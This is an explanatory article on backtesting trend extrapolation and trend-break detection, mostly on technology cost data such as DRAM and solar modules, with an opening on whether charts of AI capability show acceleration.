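# Testing trend-break detection and trend extrapolation on past technology data

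## What a backtest of a trend is, and what counts as a break

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending the line its past values have followed. Trend-break detection looks for the point where that line bends. Economists and engineers have used both on the costs of chips, chemicals and solar panels, and people who follow AI now use them on measures of what AI models can do. For them, the practical question is how much to trust a chart of AI capability that appears to bend upward.

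One such chart appeared in November 2026. OpenAI had published a score called log-perplexity for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. The score measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed a more mundane explanation. It was that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and then got the gains from two years of research all at once. gw offered this as a baseline hypothesis, without claiming to know it was true. If it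 is right, the faster fall is a catch-up and need not last. Both accounts fit the existing scores but differ about future ones.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. If a cost falls by 10% a year, from 100 to 90 to 81, each drop is smaller than the last, so the curve on an ordinary chart flattens out. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the same costs form a straight line whose slope is the rate of decline. In symbols, if p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), then log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, which is a line with slope μ.

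Solar module prices show why the scale matters. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) traces them from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 they had fallen by about 10% a year on average, but on a chart with a linear scale, nearly all of that decline would look like a flat line along the bottom edge.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so an upward bend means that the percentage growth rate has risen. Some AI measures need no logarithm. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, steady progress already looks roughly like a straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, grows by multiplication, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took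 its logarithm before fitting a trend. The choice of scale determines what counts as a bend, because constant growth on one scale is acceleration or slowdown on another.

### Slope change, level shift or luck

A trend break is a lasting change in a series' path. It can be a slope change (a new rate of progress) or a level shift (a one-off jump after which the old rate resumes). A run of good luck can look like either. The invented series below gives a technology's performance in doublings since year 1, so a gain of 1.0 in a year means performance doubled.

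| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings since year 1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Gain on the year before | – | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Gains average 1.0 up to year 7 and 1.4 in the last three years. This could be a slope change, with progress speeding up by 40% after year 7. But a level shift fits just as well, since a line with the old slope, raised by one doubling from year 8, passes through 8, 9 and 10 and comes within 0.2 of all three final values. There may also have been no break. The early gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so a gain of 1.2 is ordinary and only the 1.8 falls outside the earlier range. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, gains this scattered would still produce three years as good as these about one time in eight.

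The size of the forecast error depends on which explanation is mistaken for which. The series should reach 14.4 by year 13 if the slope changed, and about 13 if the level shifted. If the cause was luck, it should reach 13.2 provided the gains were real and lasting, but sink back towards the old line, at 12, if they were measurement errors. Confusing luck that brought lasting gains with a level shift therefore changes the forecast little. Mistaking either for a slope change makes the forecast too high by a factor of more than two for year 13 and about 16 for year 20.

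This problem arose in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, appeared to make six months of progress in about two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered that the result might be a fluke, or might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat, which would be a level shift. Todd also considered that the slope might have changed because AI had started to learn general skills that speed up all later progress, or to make its own developers much faster. Todd found the fluke and the compute jump most plausible but ruled nothing out, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases also landed above the trend.

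Real series can also combine the two kinds of break. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's index. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well.

### How a backtest works

A backtest, or hindcast, is a forecast made using only data up to a past date and then scored against what followed. For example, we can backtest the invented series from the end of year 7, hiding years 8 to 10. We first fit a trend to a window of recent data, here by averaging the last five yearly gains, which gives 0.92. The number of changes in the window is written m, so m is 5. We then add the average gain to the year 7 value once for each year ahead. The number of years ahead is the horizon, written τ, so the forecast is the year 7 value plus 0.92τ, which is 6.92 for year 8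 and 8.76 for year 10. These forecasts were too low by 0.88 and 1.44 doublings.

The next starting date is the end of year 8. The window now includes the gain of 1.8, so the average rises to 1.18 and the forecast for year 10 becomes 10.16, only 0.04 below the true value. Moving the starting date one step turned a bad miss into an almost perfect forecast, so a single starting date proves very little. Farmer and Lafond ran their backtests from every possible year to every possible horizon. They mostly used m = 5 because many of their series had only 15 or 20 points.

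The ranking of forecasting methods can also depend on how the data is split between past and future. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts of particulate air pollution. On a single split, the machine-learning method XGBoost consistently beat a naive forecast of no change. When the starting date moved forward month by month, an older seasonal statistical model beat XGBoost at every horizon.

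A short window picks up a new rate quickly, but a few odd years can throw it off. A long window is steadier but keeps forecasting the old rate well after a break. In its tests of AI measures, Epoch AI used an expanding window, which keeps all the earlier data and adds one observation at a time. Its main test used forecasts up to six months ahead.

This work is necessary because a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. A curve with enough adjustable parts can fit any past data. A ninth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all ten values in the table, and its forecast for year 11 is 227 doublings. More plausible curves have the same problem. METR's time horizons are usually read as exponential growth, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted them with an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The two shapes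 are hard to tell apart during the climb, even though they lead to very different forecasts.

How well a line fits past data is also a poor guide to how uncertain a forecast should be. The gaps between the line and the data points are small partly because the fitting procedure is designed to make them small. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier work which found that error ranges based on those gaps are too narrow, and they measured the errors of backtest forecasts instead.

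### Scoring a break detector

A break detector is a rule that raises an alarm when the evidence for a break passes a threshold. It can be a formal statistical test or a person checking a chart with a ruler. Its hit rate is the share of real breaks that it flags within a stated time. Its false-alarm rate is the share of series or periods without a break in which it flags one. The detection delay is the time from the break to the alarm, which *gridcp* (2026), a paper on detection software, measures in new observations.

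A more sensitive detector catches more breaks but also raises more false alarms, so a hit rate can't be interpreted without the corresponding false-alarm rate. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) follows the sensible practice of holding the probability of a false alarm fixed and comparing the average detection delay.

Terms vary between authors, which can mislead readers. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) defines its false-positive rate as the fraction of a detector's alarms that are false, whereas the false-alarm rate used here is the fraction of unbroken series that the detector flags. Suppose that 20 of 100 series contain a break, and that a detector has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 15 of the 20 series with breaks and 8 of the 80 without, so 8 of its 23 alarms, or about 35%, are false. Someone looking at an alarm needs the 35%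 figure, which depends on how common breaks are.

Persistence, which is tested separately from detection, means that the new rate of progress after a detected break held for a stated number of years. A detector can be right that the rate changed and still be a poor guide to the next five years if the rate soon changes back.

### Hindsight and revised data

A break in the middle of a long series is much easier to find than one at the end. In the invented series, the supposed slope change is 0.4 doublings a year. With only three gains after the bend, the standard error of the new average is about 0.26, so the change is hard to distinguish from noise. Twelve gains at the new rate would reduce the standard error to about 0.13, but that many are available only in hindsight, and someone who must decide now has just three.

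Detecting a break also requires enough data from before it. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It warned that the test had little power to detect a break with such a short record.

With hindsight, an analyst who can place the break anywhere will tend to place it where it looks strongest. Every noisy series has such a point, even if its trend never changed. A sound test therefore requires stronger evidence when the analyst searched for the date than when an outside event fixed it in advance.

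The data may also have changed since. Real-time data are the figures available at the time, before later revisions and additions. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, gives the classic example of the US index of leading economic indicators, which is supposed to turn down ahead of a recession. A recession began in November 1973, but the index published in September 1974 was still rising. The Commerce Department later revised the underlying data and, more importantly, the method of building the index, and the December 1989 version predicts the 1973 recession well. A backtest using that version would credit the index with a warning it did not give at the time.

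The effect can account for an entire result. In 2026 a paper in *Nature* reported that a Google AI system had forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations with an error score 11% lower than that of the standard US combination of models, in a backtest on the 2024/25 season. The AI system had used corrected figures, while the models in the combination had used the figures available at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available figure was later revised. Where it changed by more than a quarter, the AI system's error score was 31% lower. Where it changed by 1% or less, the two were level. A revised version of the system later topped the rankings in real time, so the flaw was in the backtest and not necessarily in the method.

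A backtest therefore has to do more than hide the later values. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) explains that a test is real-time only if the forecaster rebuilds both the data and the model at each past date from what was available then. Backtests of AI measures rarely meet that standard. Epoch AI hid later models from its trend fits, but it took METR's time horizons from the current version of the measure, and it apparently estimated its mathematics index once, from old and new models together. The early scores therefore probably reflect some later information.

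### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Backtests across dozens of technologies measure how wrong simple extrapolation has been. Researchers can run them without deciding which fluctuations were breaks, because the measured errors already include any that breaks caused. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data but judged that they were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. These backtests don't show whether anyone could have spotted the breaks in time.

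One can run statistical tests on long records of chip prices or productivity to see how often they find a break and how long the new rate lasted. These tests can't give a proper hit rate, the share of real breaks detected, because nobody knows the true break dates in these records. Simulated series do allow a hit rate, because whoever builds them chooses where the breaks go and can count every hit and false alarm. These counts apply to real technologies only to the extent that the simulation resembles them. Checking dated AI forecasts against later results comes closest to the situation of someone looking at a new chart, but these forecasts cover only a few years and a handful of measures.

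## How large forecast errors should be, with and without a break

A missed forecast is evidence of a break only if the miss is larger than an unbroken trend would normally produce. The normal size of a miss depends on whether the noise in a series fades or persists.

### A fixed line or a random walk

Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. The fixed-line model puts every year's value on one straight line, plus noise that lasts a single year:

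y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

If the cost is 20% above the trend line this year, the model still forecasts that it will be back on the line next year. Measurement error and brief shortages cause temporary deviations like this.

The random walk with drift starts each year from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n(t) is a shock whose standard deviation K is the volatility. After t years the cost equals y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far. Each shock has a permanent effect, so a factory that finds a cheaper process in year 3 still has it in year 10. Farmer and Lafond chose this model partly because it forecast better than the fixed line on average, especially at short horizons.

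The two models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same bend. In the 37 years of data that Farmer and Lafond collected on DRAM, the main working memory in computers, the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, equivalent to a 36% annual fall in cost, with a volatility of 0.38. Suppose an analyst has ten yearly changes with this average and volatility, forecasts three years ahead, and the rate of decline then doubles. After three years, the cost will be 1.35 log units below the forecast, plus or minus noise.

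Under the random walk, the 95% band around the forecast is ±1.70, as worked out below, so a miss of 1.35 falls inside it. Under the fixed line, each yearly change includes the difference between two independent noise terms, so a standard deviation of 0.38 in the changes implies a standard deviation of only 0.38/√2, or 0.27, around the line. The usual regression formula then gives a band of ±0.79. An analyst assuming the fixed line would declare a break in the second year, while one assuming the random walk would not do so until the sixth.

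Choosing the wrong model also makes the reported standard errors wrong. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) simulated series of 100 observations growing by 2.5% a period. When they fitted a line to random walks, the reported standard error of the growth rate averaged 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51, about twelve times as much. When they fitted a random walk to data from a true line, the reported error was too large, at 0.71 compared with an actual 0.07. So if a line fitted to a trending series appears to give a very precise slope, the analyst may just have picked the wrong model.

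At short horizons, wrongly using the line increases forecast error more than wrongly using the random walk. One step ahead, using the random walk when the line is the true model roughly doubles the mean squared error. Using the line when the random walk is the true model multiplies it by about 28 if the series has 200 observations, because by then the walk has moved far from any line fitted through it. That factor falls to about 1.2 for forecasts very far ahead from a short series.

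Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, found that using a unit root test to choose the model routinely beat always choosing the random walk. But Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series much too short for such tests. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, faced the same choice when relating costs to cumulative production. They found that several rough checks favoured working with yearly changes, but didn't test the question rigorously.

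Even a long record can leave it unclear whether a fixed line or a random walk is the better model. Clements and Hendry found that, for UK national income from 1870 to 1993, the fixed line's error bands were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, while the line did better at 75 and 100. The random walk seems the safer default for technology forecasts of a few years, so the rest of the calculations here use it.

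### Deriving the error variance

The forecast uses the same method as the backtest of the invented series and estimates drift as the average of the last m changes. These changes sum to the window's last value minus its first, so the average depends only on those two values.

The error at horizon τ has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their sum has variance τK². No amount of past data can reduce this part. The average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats the mistake in it every year, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². The mistake in the drift comes from past shocks, so it is independent of the future ones and the two variances add:

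error variance = K²τ + K²τ²/m = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Lafond and colleagues trace this result to a 1991 paper by Sampson. Future shocks and the misestimated drift contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the window. With m = 10 and τ = 3, future shocks contribute 3 units of K² and the drift only 0.9. With m = 5 and τ = 20, the drift contributes 80 of the 100 units. Collecting more history therefore improves long forecasts much more than short ones, provided the old history still applies.

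### Why the band needs a Student t distribution

If the analyst knew K, the error divided by K√(τ + τ²/m) would follow a standard normal distribution, and 95% of these scaled errors would lie within 1.96 of zero. In practice, the analyst estimates K from the same m changes. If those changes happen to vary unusually little, the estimate of K will be too low and the band too narrow.

The Student t distribution allows for this. It looks like a normal distribution with fatter tails, and here it has m − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% band is 2.26 with ten changes and 2.78 with five. Large normalised errors also become more common. The expected square of the error divided by the estimated volatility is

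(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5 the first factor is 2, so estimating the volatility doubles the expected squared normalised error. With m = 3 the factor is infinite, so Farmer and Lafond always used at least four changes.

After this scaling, the error distribution no longer depends on the technology's drift, its volatility or the forecast horizon. A three-year error on memory chips can be pooled with a ten-year error on polyester fibre, so one test can cover dozens of technologies.

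### How long a doubled rate stays hidden in DRAM costs

For DRAM with m = 10 and τ = 3, τ + τ²/m is 3.9. Its square root is 1.975, and multiplying by the volatility of 0.38 gives a standard deviation of 0.75. Multiplying that by 2.26 gives ±1.70 in logs, or a factor of 5.5 in either direction.

Memory that costs $100 today should cost about $26 in three years, with a 95% band from about $5 to $142. If the rate of decline doubled, the expected price would be about $7, which is a quarter of the forecast but still inside the band. There is only about a one in three chance that noise would then push the actual price below the band. For the expected price to leave the band within three years, the rate would have to reach about 2.3 times its old value.

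Waiting helps because the gap between old and new trends grows in proportion to τ, while the noise from future shocks grows with its square root. If the slope changes by δ and the 95% multiplier is c, the expected path leaves the band after

τ = c² / ((δ/K)² − c²/m)

For DRAM this gives 5.7 years. In year 5 the gap is 2.25 and the band is 2.35, and in year 6 the gap is 2.70 and the band is 2.66. Even when the gap equals the band, only about half of possible outcomes would fall outside the band, since noise is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it.

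The formula also limits which slope changes the check can detect. If δ is no larger than cK/√m, the denominator is zero or negative and the path never leaves the band, because the old drift is so uncertain that the band widens at least as fast as the gap. With ten DRAM changes, the limit is a slope change of 0.27 a year, or a 60% acceleration. The check would never detect a smaller change unless the analyst had a longer record from before the break.

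The size of the slope change relative to the volatility is what matters. The table shows this for three technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data. Each row is based on ten past changes and a rate that doubles at the date of the forecast. The last column is explained below.

| Technology | Drift per year | Volatility | Years until a doubled rate leaves the band | The same, if θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
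| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 5.7 | 19 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | never | never |

Transistors and DRAM improved at nearly the same speed, but a doubling of that speed would take about four times as long to detect in DRAM as in transistors. For solar modules, detecting a doubling would take about 13 years, even using all 33 available changes.

### When one year's luck carries into the next

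So far each shock has been independent of the one before. In many technologies a good year tends to follow a good year. Part of this comes from how people record the data, since a yearly average of a cost that drifts throughout the year mixes old and new shocks. Farmer and Lafond allow for it with one extra number, θ:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A shock v moves the cost by v in the year it arrives and by a further θv the year after. If θ is 0.63, a shock of 0.10 eventually moves the cost by 0.163. A positive θ makes runs of fast or slow progress more common, and such runs can look like slope changes. The yearly changes still have standard deviation K, but over several years they offset each other less. The factor τ + τ²/m becomes

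[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. Setting it to −1 makes every shock vanish a year later, so the series is a fixed line with temporary noise. Many real series fall somewhere between these two models. In simulations by Clements and Hendry with θ at −0.9, where shocks mostly reversed, the fixed line forecast better than the true model in samples of fewer than 100 observations.

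Farmer and Lafond needed θ = 0.63 to match the errors in their backtests. For DRAM at three years, that value widens the band from ±1.70 to ±2.13, which is a factor of about 8.5 in either direction. The expected path then takes about 19 years to leave the band if the rate of improvement doubles, and never leaves it if the rate rises by less than about 80%. These figures are rough because the formula for correlated changes is an approximation that works well for long windows but less well for a window of ten.

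The estimate of θ for DRAM alone is only 0.14, which would put the crossing just after eight years. But Farmer and Lafond warn that such short series give poor estimates of θ for any single technology. The crossing for DRAM is somewhere between six years and two decades, which is too long to wait for anyone who has to act on a break.

### What a break does to the error

If the slope changes by δ just after the forecast, the expected squared error becomes K²(τ + τ²/m) + δ²τ². If the DRAM rate doubles, the typical (root-mean-square) error at three years rises from 0.75 to 1.54. A break can therefore double the typical error while most individual errors stay inside the band.

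A level shift after the forecast adds a fixed amount to the error at every horizon. If the shift came before the forecast, its effect on the error depends on the model. Suppose a series jumps by 1.0 in the last of its eleven yearly values. The random walk forecast starts from the new level, but the jump raises its estimated drift by 0.1 a year, so it overshoots by 0.3 three years ahead. A line fitted to the same data moves only part of the way towards the new level and undershoots by 0.55 at the same horizon.

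Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series cause most serious failures in economic forecasting. If nothing shifts, a model with missing variables will usually forecast about as well as it fitted the past. After a shift, a model that keeps returning to the old average will repeatedly miss in the same direction. Two remedies are to add the latest error to the next forecast, or to forecast from recent changes, which drops the old average.

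They treat these remedies as insurance. For UK growth from 2008 to 2011, a standard model that used growth, inflation and interest rates together had a typical error of 2.04 percentage points. Rewriting the model to use changes in these variables reduced the error to 1.14 points. For UK unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where no comparable shift occurred, the same rewriting raised the error from 0.90 to 1.10 points. A forecaster in early 2008 couldn't have known whether the rewriting would help or hurt.

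One new data point also isn't enough to show whether a trend has broken. Castle and colleagues note that a break in the latest figure looks exactly like a measurement error. The forecast should follow the new figure if there was a break but ignore it if there was an error.

### When to drop the data from before a break

Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, separate breaks that come after a forecast from those already in the data. No choice of data window can help with a future break. If the break has already happened, the forecaster has to decide how much pre-break data to keep.

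Suppose the break date is known, with n1 changes before it and n2 after. The forecaster can average all of them or only the new ones. The new ones alone give an unbiased estimate of the current drift with variance K²/n2. Averaging everything has a smaller variance, K²/(n1 + n2), but it pulls the estimate back towards the old drift by n1/(n1 + n2) of the slope change δ. The new data win if

K²/n2 < K²/(n1 + n2) + [n1/(n1 + n2)]²δ²

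which simplifies to

δ > K√(1/n1 + 1/n2)

where δ is the size of the slope change in either direction. The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the average change after the break and the average before it. So it pays to drop the old data once the true slope change is larger than one standard error, in other words at a t-ratio of one. The horizon plays no part, because it multiplies the drift error of both methods equally and both face the same future shocks.

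A conventional test requires a t-ratio of about two. It is essentially the same as the DRAM band check, since dividing the error variance K²(τ + τ²/m) by τ² gives K²(1/τ + 1/m), the square of the same standard error. For DRAM with ten old changes and three new ones, the standard error is 0.25 a year. Forecasting from the new data alone should therefore give smaller errors if the decline has sped up by more than about 56%. A test at the 5% level requires a difference of about 0.55 a year, which would more than double the rate of decline. If the change falls between those two sizes, a forecaster who knew its size would drop the old data, even though a test would typically not yet confirm a break.

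The table gives the typical error of a forecast three further years ahead, in log units.

| True change in the rate of decline | Forecast from all 13 changes | Forecast from the last 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Half as fast again | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Doubled | 1.27 | 0.93 |

Switching to a new trend when there has been no break raises the typical error by 27%, and failing to switch after a doubling raises it by 36%. Because these increases are similar, a forecaster who only wants the smallest expected error has little reason to require strong proof before switching. Significance tests require strong proof because they are designed to avoid reporting breaks that did not happen. A forecaster can therefore sensibly use the new trend while telling others that the break is unproven.

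If the DRAM rate doubled, the slope would change by 0.45. With ten old changes and one new one, the standard error is 0.40, which is less than that. Forecasting from the single new change would therefore improve accuracy, on average, after one year, while a test would need about five or six years to detect the break.

A forecaster can also keep only some of the data from before a break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that the best window often starts before a known break, because the older data add some bias but reduce the noise. It should reach further back when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the series was less volatile before it. If volatility stayed the same, their result for the simple drift model implies that old changes should make up K²/(2n2δ²) of the window. For a DRAM rate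 that becomes 50% faster, with three new changes observed, that share is 48%, or about three old changes. The typical error is then 0.87, compared with 0.90 using all the data and 0.93 using only the new data. The gain is small because most of the error comes from future shocks, which no choice of window can reduce.

### When nobody knows the date or size of the break

The rule above assumes that the forecaster knows the true slope change. In practice the forecaster has only an estimate, and its standard error is the same one the rule uses as a threshold. If the forecaster switches whenever the observed t-ratio exceeds one, about a third of series with no break will trigger a switch even when the break date is fixed in advance, and most will if the forecaster also searches for the date.

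A forecaster can also require strong evidence that switching will help. This is a stricter test than checking for any break, because the true t-ratio must exceed one, not just zero. With a known break date and plenty of data, an observed t-ratio of about 2.6 gives 95% confidence that it does. A break can therefore be statistically significant but too small to be worth modelling.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a test of this kind that works even when the data can't date the break precisely. In a large number of macroeconomic series, they found that breaks which mattered for forecasting were much rarer than the usual tests indicate. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), an earlier summary of the research, reports that a break has to be very large before modelling it improves a forecast. These findings are consistent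 with the known-date rule, but they mean it can be used much less often. The case for switching early is strongest when the date comes from outside the series, such as from the introduction of a new manufacturing process, and there is some reason to expect a large effect.

Pesaran and Timmermann measured how much forecast accuracy is lost when the date of a break is unknown. They simulated series of 100 observations in which one variable depended on its own past and on a second variable, and they changed the strength of the second variable's effect after observation 75. When they treated the date as unknown, they estimated it with the Bai–Perron method, a standard procedure for finding several breaks in a series. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error compared with using all the data.

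| Method | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|
| Data after the true break date | 25% | 63% |
| Data after the estimated date | 14% | 60% |
| Average of forecasts from many windows, no date needed | 21% | 44% |

When the break was large, having to estimate its date added almost nothing to the forecast error. When the break was small, estimating the date lost nearly half the benefit of allowing for the break, and averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths gave smaller errors. With no break, estimating a date raised the error by only about 2%, and averaging raised it by 3%.

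Estimated break dates also tended to be too early. When a large break came at observation 75, the average estimate was 62, so the data treated as new included many observations from before the break. Calculating the ideal mix of old and new data generally gave slightly worse forecasts than using everything after the estimated break, because the calculation depends on the date and size of the break, and the estimates of both were noisy.

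Those simulations had at least 25 observations after the break. A forecaster with three yearly figures after the break has a much weaker basis for estimating the break date. Averaging over windows is then a reasonable compromise, since it moves the forecast part of the way towards the new trend without relying on a single date.

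## Backtests across dozens of technologies

The error formula for a random walk with drift predicts how large forecast errors should be when the trend does not break. Researchers have tested it, and compared methods of extrapolation, mostly on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and collaborators built the database from research articles, government reports and market studies, including whatever series they could find.

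### A database made mostly of successes

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from this collection. After removing near-duplicates, they had 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer, with one cost or price for each year. They dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably, which left 53. Of these, 39 are labelled "chemical", a category that here includes metals such as aluminium. The chemical series end abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

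Most of the series are short. Half cover 15 years or less, though the one for US milk covers 79. The series are also crude measures of progress. Television sets, for example, improved greatly over the decades, but a series of prices per set doesn't capture that improvement.

The 13 rejected series include crude oil, maize, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at some past date couldn't have known which technologies would be rejected, so the backtest contains some hindsight. The filter matters even more for the study of breaks. If a cost fell by 10% a year for a decade and then climbed back to its starting level over the next, its average change would be zero and it would fail the test. The filter therefore tends to remove technologies whose progress reversed, which is about the worst kind of break for a forecaster. Farmer and Lafond found that their results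 barely changed when they discarded half of the 53 technologies at random, but that check can't show the effect of the series they had already dropped.

Some selection happened even earlier. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the series come from published studies of falling costs. Researchers who study falling costs have little reason to follow a product that failed.

### Rival laws of progress

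*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws using 62 technologies from the database. The two most relevant here are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, in its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacturing. The other four laws used annual production, a one-year lag, or a combination of two variables.

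At each past date, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to all the earlier data and forecast all the later years. They soon dropped a law that combined time with cumulative production because it fitted the past well but gave large and erratic forecast errors, which is typical of a model with too many parameters. The remaining five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors.

Their summary figure, error growth of about 2.5% a year, is easy to misread. They measured each error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast cost, ignored its sign, and took the square root. They chose the square root because it made the errors grow roughly in a straight line with the horizon τ:

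√|log₁₀(actual) − log₁₀(forecast)| = a + bτ

The starting value a was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five laws, and the slope b was between 0.024 and 0.028. The 2.5% figure is b, the yearly increase in the square root of a logarithm. The table converts it into ordinary costs, using a = 0.17 and b = 0.025.

| Years ahead | Root error | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 1.22 |
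| 10 | 0.42 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 2.81 |

The typical miss after 20 years is roughly a factor of three. If the error in cost grew by 2.5% a year, as the figure could be misread to mean, the miss would be only about 64%.

Wright's law forecast most accurately, followed closely by Moore's law, whose errors grew slightly faster at long horizons. The difference between the two was of borderline statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The most predictable products included beer, sodium and refined sugar.

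The two laws perform alike because production usually grows at a steady rate. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the logarithm of solar module cost fell by an average of 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Cumulative production therefore doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling brought the cost down by 23%. As long as both rates hold, forecasts based on time and on cumulative production give the same answer.

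Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would forecast a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would forecast the same rate of decline as before. A cost series can therefore have a break when plotted against time but not when plotted against production. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test which law was right.

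### Why one study found a large gap between the laws

Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012) also backtested 62 technologies and found that forecasts from production beat forecasts from time, even in randomly chosen subsets. Lafond and colleagues later measured this advantage on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law, which forecasts from production, the true future production for every year. Even with this information, which no real forecaster has, it was only slightly more accurate than forecasting from time. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

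Their explanation is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. Wright's law needs those ups and downs, because they reveal how strongly cost responds to production. Let r be the average yearly growth of cumulative production and σ the standard deviation of that growth. If r stays the same in future, knowing production shrinks the part of the expected squared error that comes from a misjudged trend by the fraction

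σ² / (σ² + r²)

For ethylene, with r = 0.114 and σ = 0.005, that is 0.2%. For laser diodes, whose output grew in bursts, it is 37%. The figure is below 10% for 43 of the 51 products, so Wright's law had little room to do better.

By contrast, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend, according to Lafond and colleagues. The choice of technologies probably explains much of the disagreement. In the working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007), Alberth used only 12 technologies and looked for ones whose production was still growing. They included laser diodes and solar modules, two of the few products whose growth was uneven enough to favour Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond rejected two others, Brazilian ethanol and electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines, because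 they had no reliable yearly decline in cost, so a time trend had little to extrapolate.

Alberth scored forecasts by the number of production doublings ahead, from one to six, and found almost no average bias in the logarithms. Individual forecasts could still miss by a lot, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For gas-turbine electricity, forecasts two doublings ahead, or eight to nine years, ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it. Some of these misses were nearly as large as the total fall in cost over the 16 years of data, which was about 22%, from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour.

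The other backtests agree partly because they share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and use largely the same data. Their agreement shows that the results hold across different methods, but it is not independent replication on new technologies. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

### Whether real errors match the formula

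Farmer and Lafond tested whether forecast errors were as large as expected, which ranking the laws doesn't show. They used their backtests of the random walk with a five-change window, which produced 8,212 forecasts. Of these, 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead, the limit they set for their main analysis.

Long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. US milk accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, and together with aluminium, magnesium, transistors, DRAM and solar modules it accounts for 55%. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight didn't change the overall pattern.

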